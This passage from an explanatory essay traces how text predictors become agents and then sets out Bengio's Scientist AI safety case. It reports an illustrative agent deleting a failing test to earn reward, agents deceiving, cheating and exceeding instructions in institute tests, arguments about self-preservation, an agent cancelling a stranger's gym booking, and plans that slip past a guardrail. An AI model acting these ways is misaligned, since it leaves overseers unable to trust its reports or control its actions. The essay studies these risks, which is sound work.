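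Drexler also proposed a way to discourage manipulative advice. An adviser trained on how well clients do overall gains by steering their decisions. Developers could remove that incentive by training it on how well each option turns out, given that the client has chosen it. This solution is limited because only the option that someone chooses gets tested, as in the example of the clinic with two treatments. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, and said researchers needed to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

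### What a text predictor learns

Language models were the systems that became general enough to test these forecasts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model predicts each word of existing text, such as an old forum post, from the words before it.

During pretraining, the model gets the real next word from the post, whatever it predicted. Its predictions therefore can't steer the text towards something easier to predict, and they can't change what anyone does, because somebody wrote the post years ago. When people use the model afterwards, its words do become part of the text and do affect readers, but pretraining never rewarded it for those effects, just as training on historical data never rewards a forecaster for influencing events.

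*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea that a pretrained model could be a safe and very useful oracle. It compares the model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which people write things, post them online and have them end up in training data. The model treats a prompt as text the camera has already shown and predicts what comes next. To get a useful answer, the user therefore has to describe a situation in which a useful text would follow.

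GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already had some training beyond pretraining, was given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It continued with the word "Unfortunately" and explained that there was no single solution, which is a good prediction of what such a document would contain. When the title instead described a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model produced an introduction announcing a full solution. But a prediction of such a report isn't necessarily the model's best attempt at a solution.

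The same limit affects harder questions. If someone asks a model trained on medical textbooks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most likely continuation is a summary of what doctors have already written. A better prompt might be the opening of a paper about an experiment nobody has done, which leaves the model to predict the result. Predicting it well would take an understanding of biology that goes beyond the textbooks.

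A prompt can also lead a model to predict an AI's writing instead of a person's. If the prompt describes a flawless solution, published today, to a problem nobody has been able to solve, the most likely explanation may be that a powerful AI wrote it. A good predictor would then predict what that AI would write, including anything meant to deceive people. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the most serious dangers of their approach, and recommend prompts that make the model predict people working in a world without such systems. However, a prediction of human work can't be better than the best work people could conceivably do.

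### Goals borrowed from the text

A predictor has to represent goals, even if it has none, because people write to achieve goals. Suppose a transcript shows a salesman offering an extended warranty to a customer who has just said no. The most likely next line is another attempt to sell it. To predict that line, the model has to account for what the salesman wants and how he might get it. If a real customer reads the model's line, it may persuade them as well as a salesman's would.

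Hubinger and colleagues argue that a pure predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. So a predictor's outputs can serve a goal that the predictor itself doesn't have. Which goal they serve, if any, depends on the character the prompt leads it to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues also ask whether pretraining might produce a system with a hidden goal, which predicts text well only to avoid being changed. They think this is less likely than with most kinds of training. A network that already has a good picture of the world needs very little extra to aim at predicting the next word, whereas "do what people would want" takes a great deal of specifying. If the intended goal is short, training is less likely to settle on some other short goal that produces the same behaviour. This argument is theoretical, and nobody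 can yet directly measure what is simple for a neural network. They also caution that a good predictor of people must be able to represent long-term planning, so later training can use the planning machinery already there.

### From a plan to a loop

Two further steps turn a predictor into an agent: giving it a scaffold with tools and training it with reinforcement learning. A small example shows how the two steps add different things.

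Suppose a museum's website starts rejecting every ticket payment. The manager asks a language model for a plan, and it suggests reading the error log, finding the faulty line of code, correcting it and running the payment test. The model is working as what Karnofsky calls a tool, because the manager can follow its advice, change it or ignore it.

Now a programmer writes a short program, called a scaffold, around the same model. The scaffold prompts the model for the next command, giving it the goal, a list of permitted commands and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a command that opens the error log. The scaffold runs it, adds the contents of the log to the record and prompts the model again. The log shows an expired security certificate, so the model's next output is a command to renew the certificate, which wasn't in the original plan. This continues until the model outputs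 a word that means it has finished.

The network is the same in both cases. The scaffold lets the network's outputs take effect directly, feeds the results back to it and repeats the goal at every step. The system as a whole now selects commands because they lead towards working payments, so it is an agent, although the model inside may still only be predicting what a competent engineer would type next.

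Reinforcement learning changes the network. Suppose the payment test keeps failing because it is out of date. The model gives a 60% probability to updating the test, 35% to asking the manager and 5% to deleting the test. A company runs thousands of jobs like this one and rewards each run that ends with no failing tests. Deleting the test earns the reward quickly and every time, so training makes it more likely, even though no engineer in the original text would have recommended it and nobody at the company labelled it as correct. In the tool version, the manager would have seen "delete the test" and could have objected.

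In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that companies use reinforcement learning in three ways after pretraining. They reward models for reasoning their way to answers that someone can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. The third kind of training can teach even a chatbot without tools to flatter people, because raters often give higher marks to what they want to hear than to what is true.

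### Does reinforcement learning make a new agent or choose a character?

Reinforcement learning may turn a predictor into a system that works out how to get rewards. Or the model may remain a predictor, but one that predicts a particular sort of author whatever the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues call the second possibility the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) conditioning hypothesis, and consider it plausible but uncertain.

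Some mathematics supports it. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that training with this penalty approximates updating the pretrained model on evidence. If the pretrained model gives a reply the probability p₀, and the reply earns the reward R, the ideal result of training is

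p = p₀ e^(R/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say someone reports an error code on their boiler. The pretrained model gives a 10% probability to helpful instructions and 90% to other continuations, such as a second person complaining about the same code. Helpful instructions earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With β at 0.5, the probability of helpful instructions rises to about 45%. With β at 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%. No reply appears that the pretrained model considered impossible.

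However, the formula describes the model's outputs, and different networks could produce the same outputs. One network might predict what a helpful engineer would write, while another might work out what raters reward and write that. Their answers would match on familiar questions but could differ on unfamiliar ones. Wei Dai describes a similar pair of systems, one of which aims at the correct label and the other at a low reported loss.

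Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could lead from the first kind of network to the second. The network might begin by predicting a very helpful person, and training might then remove everything about that person except the planning, because the rest no longer increases reward. Or a full description of the right helpful person might be so long that a simple goal, combined with the ability to infer what is rewarded, produces the same behavior with a shorter description. They suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, so that the model has to remain a general predictor. This should help mainly against the first way.

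### Evidence from models in use

Researchers have begun to measure how far language models pursue the goals people give them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that takes a model's abilities into account, so a model that can add but stops halfway through totalling a bill counts as less goal-directed. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of the results, goal-directedness in this sense is distinct from performance, and a model's level of it carries over between tasks.

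Arghal and colleagues' own, more detailed study had GPT-OSS-20B move around a grid, running in a simple loop like the museum's. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to full mazes. For each combination of size and complexity, the model made ten attempts at each of ten grids. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest. Across grid sizes, that share fell from 100% on open floors to 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

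Even when a key was useless and lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. The model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, this is a small, harmless case of a goal learned from human writing competing with the goal in the prompt.

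Probes recovered a map of the grid from the model's network activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, so many of the errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open floor. Another probe, applied before the model began to reason in words, correctly predicted all of its first five moves 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. This suggests that the model had a rough plan a few moves ahead.

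It is less clear that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity to represent a different position for itself or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They also tested a model that had already finished training, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the planning.

Reports of misbehaviour come from much messier settings. Scientific American describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the agents' maximum capabilities. Some of the prompts contained mistakes, but in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. A column in Newsday quotes the institute's conclusion, in an incident report, that deception had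 "emerged as a byproduct" of a model's attempts at a difficult task. The column adds that, in a separate July study, the institute reported that every new model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

### Bengio's explanation, and some alternatives

Bengio, the lead author of the Scientist AI proposal, traces such behaviour to both stages of training. Pretraining passes on the goals of the people who wrote the training text, in which staying alive and in control of one's circumstances are pervasive themes. After reinforcement learning, the system behaves as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals will tend to find these two. Bengio uses words such as "try" only as shorthand for this mechanism. He predicts that the misbehaviour will get worse as models become more capable,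 unless developers change how they train them.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly concludes that a system trained to pursue goals competently, then given tools and enough knowledge of its situation, may act to preserve itself even if nobody designed it to. The paper cites researchers at Palisade, who study this behaviour and suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems is part of the cause. If they are right, telling a model after such training not to resist being switched off will only partly solve the problem.

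Drexler had already disputed part of this reasoning, arguing that reinforcement learning systems don't seek rewards and needn't produce agents, since rewards are only signals that a training program uses to adjust a network. Bengio's account is consistent with the first point, because he describes trained systems as acting as if they were pursuing what training rewarded. The two disagree mainly about scope. Drexler expected training on bounded tasks to produce systems with bounded aims, but an agent that cheats on a test by attacking a computer outside the test environment has gone beyond the bounds of its task.

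A more modest explanation is that the agents had broad instructions and a lot of access. Scientific American notes that an agent with a broad enough goal can do damage by exploiting ambiguities in the rules, even without an agenda of its own. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the behaviour to an older problem in machine learning. This explanation is compatible with Bengio's account of reinforcement learning but gives less support to his concern about self-preservation, since an agent can exploit a loophole without valuing its own survival.

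Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Tighter rules and better monitoring would help with ambiguous instructions, and different training text would help with borrowed goals. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, developers would have to change what they reward or rely on it less. Researchers with access to a company's intermediate models could separate these causes by taking copies of one model saved after pretraining and after each kind of reinforcement learning, and running them all in the same scaffold on the same tasks. For example, a tendency to fetch useless keys that was already present after pretraining would have come from text, while a tendency to delete failing tests that appeared only after training on coding tasks would have come from rewards.

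### The forecasts in hindsight

Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could come about without a built-in measure of what to maximise. Pretraining produced general-purpose systems without rewarding them for the consequences of their output, and people first used them largely as he had imagined, by reading the output and deciding what to do. He was also right that programmers could separate calculating from acting, but this separation made it easy to add the acting later, as the museum's programmer did. A commenter on a repost of Karnofsky's objection had predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Scientist AI relies on the same separation, and would keep the agency in the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

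Yudkowsky was right that a great deal of software would act without asking, and that people would struggle to check what advanced systems told them. He was less right about software's ability to understand what a user wants, which he listed in 2012 among the components that nobody knew how to build. Language models acquired a good working version of this ability by predicting human text, though a model that understands what a user wants does not necessarily act on it.

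Gwern's economic forecast has held up best. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists some of the year's large AI jobs, including the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, checked them and drafted repairs. Such jobs take many steps, each dependent on the last, and having a person approve each one would use up most of the time saved. The technical forecast was partly right. Genewein and colleagues expect that agents' own experience may replace human text as training data if the text runs out, but models gained most of their knowledge of the world by predicting existing text. Gwern later wrote that the danger of agents arising inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a pure text predictor, turned out to be so good at imitating agents.

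Drexler correctly expected companies to sell AI as a service and to give agents bounded tasks. His forecast fits less well now that a single model translates, writes code and runs for days with broad access to other computers.

The success of agents shows that customers will pay for them, not that oracles are unsafe. The evidence of cheating and deception comes from models trained with reinforcement learning, most of them running in scaffolds with tools, so it counts against reinforcement learning and scaffolding much more than against text prediction. An oracle still has other problems, including self-fulfilling forecasts and prompts that lead it to imitate a dangerous author. A safe oracle also doesn't restrain agents that other people build.

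The advantage of agents also varies by task. Gwern's argument about speed depends on how much of the total time the person takes up. If an oracle suggests a new drug molecule, chemists might spend a week reading before they decide whether to make it. If the trials then take ten years, replacing the chemists with an agent would save about 0.2% of the time.

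## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's design for a capable predictor that neither imitates people nor learns from rewards. Bengio argues that language models pick up goals from both kinds of training. Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write, and nothing in its training would depend on the effects of its answers. Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero to develop it.

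### From a cautious estimate to a safety case

Some of the mathematics comes from earlier work on the narrower question of how an oracle that is unsure how the world works can judge whether an action is too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; published at the UAI conference in 2025), by Bengio, Michael Cohen and others, describes an oracle that weighs many theories at once. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers as observations come in. The updated value is the theory's posterior probability.

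They prove that if the true theory is on the list and has prior probability p, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δp is at most δ. The oracle can therefore keep every theory with a posterior of at least δp and use the highest estimate of harm that any of them gives. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is no higher than that estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true theory's prior is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, so the cutoff is 0.01. An agent wants to open a valve in a chemical plant. Four theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and their estimates of the chance of an explosion are 0.1%, 2%, 30% and 90% respectively. The weighted average is about 1.2%, but the cautious estimate is 30%, from the least likely theory that meets the cutoff. If the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the agent could open the valve under the average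 but not under the cautious estimate. The method's weakness is that nobody knows the true theory's prior. If the designers guess low to be safe, far-fetched theories also meet the cutoff, and their risk estimates can block almost any action.

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a general system based on this way of reasoning. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and a neural network would answer questions by averaging over those theories. They wanted scientists to use the system for research, including research on safe superintelligence, and developers to use it as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the safety case from mid-2026, adds a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

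The safety case is theoretical and reports no trained predictor. LawZero proposed experiments to test its assumptions when announcing it in July 2026. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried its methods for sampling theories only in narrow fields where the theories are short.

One experiment on LawZero's *Research* page used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers blanked out parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Since developers have used blanking during training, a model might be able to tell when it is in training, which matters to anyone who relies on tests. But the experiment doesn't show whether Scientist AI would work.

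### Following one claim through the system

Suppose that on 3 March 2026 a manufacturer's website includes the sentence "Our heater is safe to leave on overnight." A language model trained on this page learns to assign the sentence a higher probability, whether or not it is true.

Scientist AI's training would start by rewriting the source text, a step that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. For example, a heater manufacturer's safety claim would become "The manufacturer's website stated on 3 March 2026 that its heater is safe to leave on overnight", which is true even if the heater is a fire hazard. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a similar example, in which a company's statement about its product is evidence only that the company made the statement. The rewritten text would present direct measurements, such as a temperature log from a sensor on the heater's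 casing, as plain facts, along with proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run. It would present almost everything else as something that somebody said.

The system then treats the truth of the claim as a hidden variable, a yes-or-no fact that is not recorded directly in the data. For every record of the form "someone claimed X", the system has to consider "X is true" as one possible cause of the claim. Another possible cause is the manufacturer's wish to sell heaters.

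Here is how the calculation might go, with invented numbers. Before seeing the website, the system gives an 80% probability that the heater is safe. The manufacturer would call it safe 95% of the time if it were, and 70% of the time if it weren't. After reading the claim, the probability is

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.84.

The claim makes little difference because the manufacturer would probably have made it even if the heater were unsafe. The sensor log then shows the casing reaching 110°C, a reading that has a 5% chance if the heater is safe and a 60% chance if it isn't. This reading lowers the probability that the heater is safe to 31%.

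Scientist AI would have to weigh every theory of how the world works. Shorter theories get a higher prior probability. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves that probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Averaging over the theories that fit the data keeps the system from relying on only one of several equally good explanations.

No computer could do this calculation exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The training loss reaches zero only when all the network's answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers match the posterior in this way. An honest predictor can be wrong because the evidence is poor, but its answer doesn't depend on what people will do with it.

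The predictor can answer immediately or with the help of the Explainer, a trained component that suggests which hidden facts bear on a question. If a user asks whether the heater will start a fire tonight, the Explainer might suggest the statement "the heater is safe to leave on overnight". The predictor gives this a 31% probability, and puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 if it is true and 1 in 500 if it is false. The weighted average gives an overall chance of fire of about 0.14%. The Explainer only suggests what to consider, and the predictor supplies every probability. The user can read the suggested statements and ask about any of them.

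### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training means the real-world effects of a system's answers never influence which version of the system is kept. The rule applies to the loss, the updates to the network and the choice among saved copies. If LawZero released two versions and kept the one whose warnings prevented more fires, it would break the rule, even with a good motive.

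The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It learns to answer questions such as "What happens if the system publishes 0.14%?", but the training program blocks any adjustment that would reward it for causing a particular outcome. LawZero can add the actual outcome to the data for a later training run, as an ordinary record.

Wei Dai worried that an oracle could get a perfect score by changing the correct label. Scientist AI partly addresses this worry because its predictor's target is the posterior for a dataset that is already fixed, so the predictor's outputs cannot change the target.

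Bengio and colleagues define the property mathematically using symmetry. Swapping futures that are equally likely given the past turns a predictor into a counterpart, and training must treat the two predictors alike. In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% comes true, so a forecaster could steer the number. The symmetry here mirrors the number's path around 0, so a forecaster that makes an upward move more likely at 2 must make a downward move equally more likely at −2. It therefore can't steer towards 5, which would require an upward push at both places. It can, however, steer towards 0, which requires a downward push at 2 and an upward push at −2.

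They prove that the exact posterior has this kind of symmetry. A partly trained network may not, because its errors can be lopsided, so they require only the training process to have it. They concede that this symmetry is hard to test from outside.

The rule applies within a training run, so it doesn't prevent the selection Hudson warned about, in which developers copy the best-performing versions of a model.

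### Deciding whether to release an answer

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability, p, of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold, α.

Telling the user about the heater's fire risk would probably make a fire less likely, so the answer goes out. Now suppose the user asks how to disable the heater's safety cut-out, and the predictor estimates that answering would raise the chance of a fire this winter from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31. If α is 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer. (All of these numbers are invented.)

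The same check could apply to the actions of another company's agent. Lu and Bengio describe an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an AI agent to move him up a gym-class waiting list. The agent found that the booking system didn't verify who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail would have estimated the harm from that cancellation before it went through, but would have blocked it only if the guardrail's designers had counted losing a place in a gym class as a harm.

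Choosing the harms is difficult. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that held up under optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They also assume that saying nothing is safe, but silence could endanger someone who smells gas and asks whether to leave the house.

### The probability of a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm would approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if running it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

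P(dangerous predictor after t steps of training) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms rely on sorting predictors into bands by loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among untrained networks with random starting values. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors in a band.

Here is an example with three bands and invented numbers. The shares are per billion predictors.

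| Loss | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 4 | 80 | 20 times |
| Medium | 30% | 6 | 60 | 10 times |
| Low | 60% | 2 | 100 | 50 times |

R_shell is 6 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 300 per billion, or about one in 3.3 million. The actual probability is 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 86 per billion. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share with the worst increase, even though they come from different bands. The proof uses the same sum with variables in place of these numbers.

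The theorem is simple, and its usefulness depends on whether the two quantities are small. If C_bad were 200 million, the bound in this example would exceed 1 and rule out nothing.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

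They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caveat matters because a neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so one flaw can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of networks underestimate harm whenever a user sounds cheerful, and the chatbot keeps its users cheerful, the probability that all 10,000 errors occur is close to 1%.

An appendix makes the argument geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If the space has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm, an arrow pointing in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 100. The chance that it has at least 5% there is below 10⁻⁸⁹. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a concentration need not be rare if a network's errors tend to fall in the harmful directions.

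The case for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training signal steers training towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Researchers could check for this by testing whether anything the training program responds to, such as the size of its adjustments, also predicts which networks are dangerous.

Nobody can compute either quantity for a realistic system. Red-teaming, in which testers search for failures, could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't show that R_shell is small. The low-loss bands, where a finished predictor would be, are the hardest to sample because random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones.

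### Which parts are proved

| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous share in each band by at most C_bad | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Confident errors become rare with enough computation | Proved, if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
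| Developers can build a fully consequence-invariant training process | Argued |
| "X is true" comes to mean inside the system what people mean by it | Argued |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough over a whole deployment | Assumed |

The last row is easy to overlook. Even if each answer might add only a little risk, a million answers together could add a lot. Designers would have to show how the limit on risk from a single answer relates to the limit for the whole deployment.

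The paper by Bengio and colleagues also gives a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With unlimited computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. But every real predictor is only partway through that training, and the result doesn't rule out that such a predictor is dangerous.

The safety case covers only a predictor that is itself misaligned. Bengio and colleagues leave out several other ways in which Scientist AI could do harm:

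- Honest mistakes. If no evidence yet shows that the heater's coating gives off a toxic gas, an honest predictor will miss it. The theorem measures danger against the posterior, so such a predictor doesn't count as dangerous.
- Misuse by people who put accurate answers to harmful ends.
- Adversarial queries, worded to trick the system. Contextualization should help here, because "ignore previous instructions" would become a record that somebody wrote those words, but the analysis doesn't cover such attacks.
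- Agents that developers build on top of the predictor.
- Several predictors interacting, as when two banks' oracles each respond to the other's forecasts.

They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the prior in order to steer the answers.

### What the system does with moral statements

Many sentences aren't factual claims. Scientist AI would record "Red is the best colour" as something a particular person said, and would treat "torture is wrong" the same way. Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone can agree on whether a person said that torture is wrong. This includes philosophers who think moral sentences express attitudes and can't be true or false. The designers therefore don't need to settle whether moral sentences can be true before they prepare the data.

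Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that definitely have a truth value. They do not promise that the system's answers will converge on the moral truth, even if moral claims can be true or false.

The heater example shows why convergence would be difficult. A temperature log helps to distinguish "the heater is safe" from "the manufacturer wants to sell heaters". No comparable measurement distinguishes "torture is wrong" from "nearly everyone condemns torture", because people would write the same things in either case. The system's probability for the moral claim would therefore depend largely on its prior. It could do much better at predicting how many Canadians would call a tax unfair, but that wouldn't settle whether the tax is unfair.

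People's moral judgements also affect the system through the guardrail, because people choose the harms and the thresholds. For ambiguous rules, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system weigh the plausible interpretations and reject an action if the risk of violating one of them is too high. Suppose a hospital's rule forbids deceiving patients, and the system gives a 30% probability to an interpretation on which placebos are deceptive. With a threshold of 5%, it would reject giving a placebo. This approach makes loopholes harder to exploit, but a minority view can then decide a contested moral question whenever it is the more restrictive one.

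### Could a goal arise anyway?

The 2025 proposal gives two reasons to think that Scientist AI is unlikely to develop a learned goal. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, which lowers its prior, and planning uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. According to the safety case, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way to be dangerous, whether the cause is a hidden goal or an ordinary flaw. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare.

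However, a goal is a very compact way to coordinate errors. If a goal takes 100 extra bits to describe, the penalty is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is still reassuring but far smaller than 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. As Hubinger and colleagues noted about language models, a good predictor of people already has to represent planning. If a goal could reuse that machinery for ten extra bits, the penalty would be only 1,024. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a real network, or how well description length measures how easily training produces a given network.

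A predictor can also lie on one question in a million and hardly change its average loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, which makes such lies increase the loss more but doesn't eliminate them.

Consequence-invariant training removes a known cause of learned goals, which is a good reason to expect fewer of them than from reinforcement learning. Experiments are needed to find out how many fewer.

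### Knowledge that the predictor can't put into words

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it has learned when training rewards only answers that match the data. A system trained on text may have learned that a heater is dangerous and still output what a typical reviewer would write about it.

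Scientist AI's hidden variables are an attempt to solve this. The training data distinguish "the heater is safe" from "a reviewer says the heater is safe", and users ask about the first. But the network still has to learn what "the heater is safe" means. If careful reviewers were right in every case that can be checked against the data, the variable might come to mean "a careful reviewer would call it safe". The two meanings differ only when careful reviewers are wrong, which is when people would most want an independent answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because whether the heater is actually safe explains measurements, complaints and reviews together. They suggest testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

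A harder case is knowledge that can't be put into words. An experienced mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to say what sounds wrong. A network could have a lot of such knowledge, and the Explainer couldn't report it. Bengio and colleagues agree that they have not fully solved this problem. They add that an explanation has to improve the predictions and be consistent with the system's other probabilities, so a plausible but false explanation raises the loss. A network that gave good explanations almost everywhere, and misleading estimates only where they mattered for safety, could still pass this check. For that case, they rely on the argument that such predictors are rare.

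### Learning causes without acting

Another objection is that a system can't learn what causes what just by watching. Suppose fires are more common in homes where people plug heaters into extension leads. The leads may cause the fires, or old houses may have too few sockets and also bad wiring that causes the fires. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but plugging a heater into a lead and measuring the lead's temperature might.

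Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2025 proposal that the system can design experiments for people to run. It would favour the experiments it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose it gives each explanation a 50% probability, and a laboratory test has a 90% chance of showing overheating if the leads are to blame and a 10% chance if the wiring is. The test's expected information gain is about 0.53 bits, out of the one bit needed to settle the question. A survey whose likely results are the same under both explanations would provide no information. The existing data also contain the results of many experiments that people have done.

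This answer works well for much of science, where somebody has to do the laboratory work anyway. It is weaker for skills that take rapid trial and error, such as debugging a large program. For these skills, the scaffold could run searches and tests and pass the results to the predictor as new information. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues allow this only if the results never train the predictor to steer outcomes. If developers let it learn from the success of its own actions, the theorem no longer applies.

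Designing experiments also brings back some risk, because a system that favours informative results might favour experiments that tamper with the source of the information. The 2025 proposal would exclude such experiments and have a guardrail check the rest.

### Rewriting the world's text

Everything after the first step depends on the rewriting, and there is no complete algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues specify only what the rewriting has to achieve.

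Some cases are easy, such as a company's praise of its own product, but others require judgement. The safety case reasonably lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but somebody has to decide which other statements count as verified. A published medical trial contains measurements, but readers have to trust that the researchers reported them accurately. If the software records a fraudulent result as a direct measurement, the predictor will treat it as certain and adjust its other beliefs to fit.

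There is so much text to rewrite that software has to do most of it, and a language model is the obvious candidate. A biased language model could influence what Scientist AI takes to be fact. Recording statements as claims by default limits the damage, but leaves the system less certain than it could be. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the rewriting software remain possible.

### Turning the predictor into an agent, and doing it in time

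In May 2026, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview with Bengio. The host, Rob Wiblin, raised the objection that the world wants agents. Bengio said he had focused too much on predictors when presenting the idea, and that an honest predictor can become a safe agent. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the system would use those estimates to choose actions. He said much the same mathematics would show that the agent was safe.

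The safety case published that summer doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as current research. The guarantee may not carry over easily, because an agent that searches through many plans can find the ones whose risk the predictor underestimates. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, each with a 5% chance of serious harm, and the guardrail's limit is 1%. For one plan in 200, the predictor wrongly puts the risk below 1%. A plan picked at random would almost certainly fail the check, but an agent that searches through all 1,000 will find about five that pass despite being over the limit. Bengio and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their 2025 proposal, in which a search for plans that satisfy both a demanding goal and a safety rule turns up loopholes in the rule.

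According to Wiblin's summary, unnamed critics argue that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and that it may come too late because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Wiblin himself doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, since companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies are too absorbed in competing with each other to try a different approach.

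LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. The most important use for the predictor is as a guardrail, and a small one isn't enough for that. According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. On cost, Bengio responds that Scientist AI can reuse most of the techniques and data behind current models. On timing, he argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches, and that companies could use an early version as a guardrail fairly soon.

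The early version of Scientist AI has the weakest guarantee. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models, but Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor in their safety case does not start from one. Their argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to networks that start with random values. A network that has already learned from human text, and perhaps from rewards, may have goals before its training as a Scientist AI begins.

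## Kidney allocation and rule-breaking: what a system learns from labelled decisions

Scientist AI would record a moral statement as something a person said and leave open whether it is true. People who want moral answers from a system without goals could instead collect many situations, list the options in each, label the best one, and train a selector on the labels. The selector would work like the phone software that picks one photograph from a burst, except that it would pick actions.

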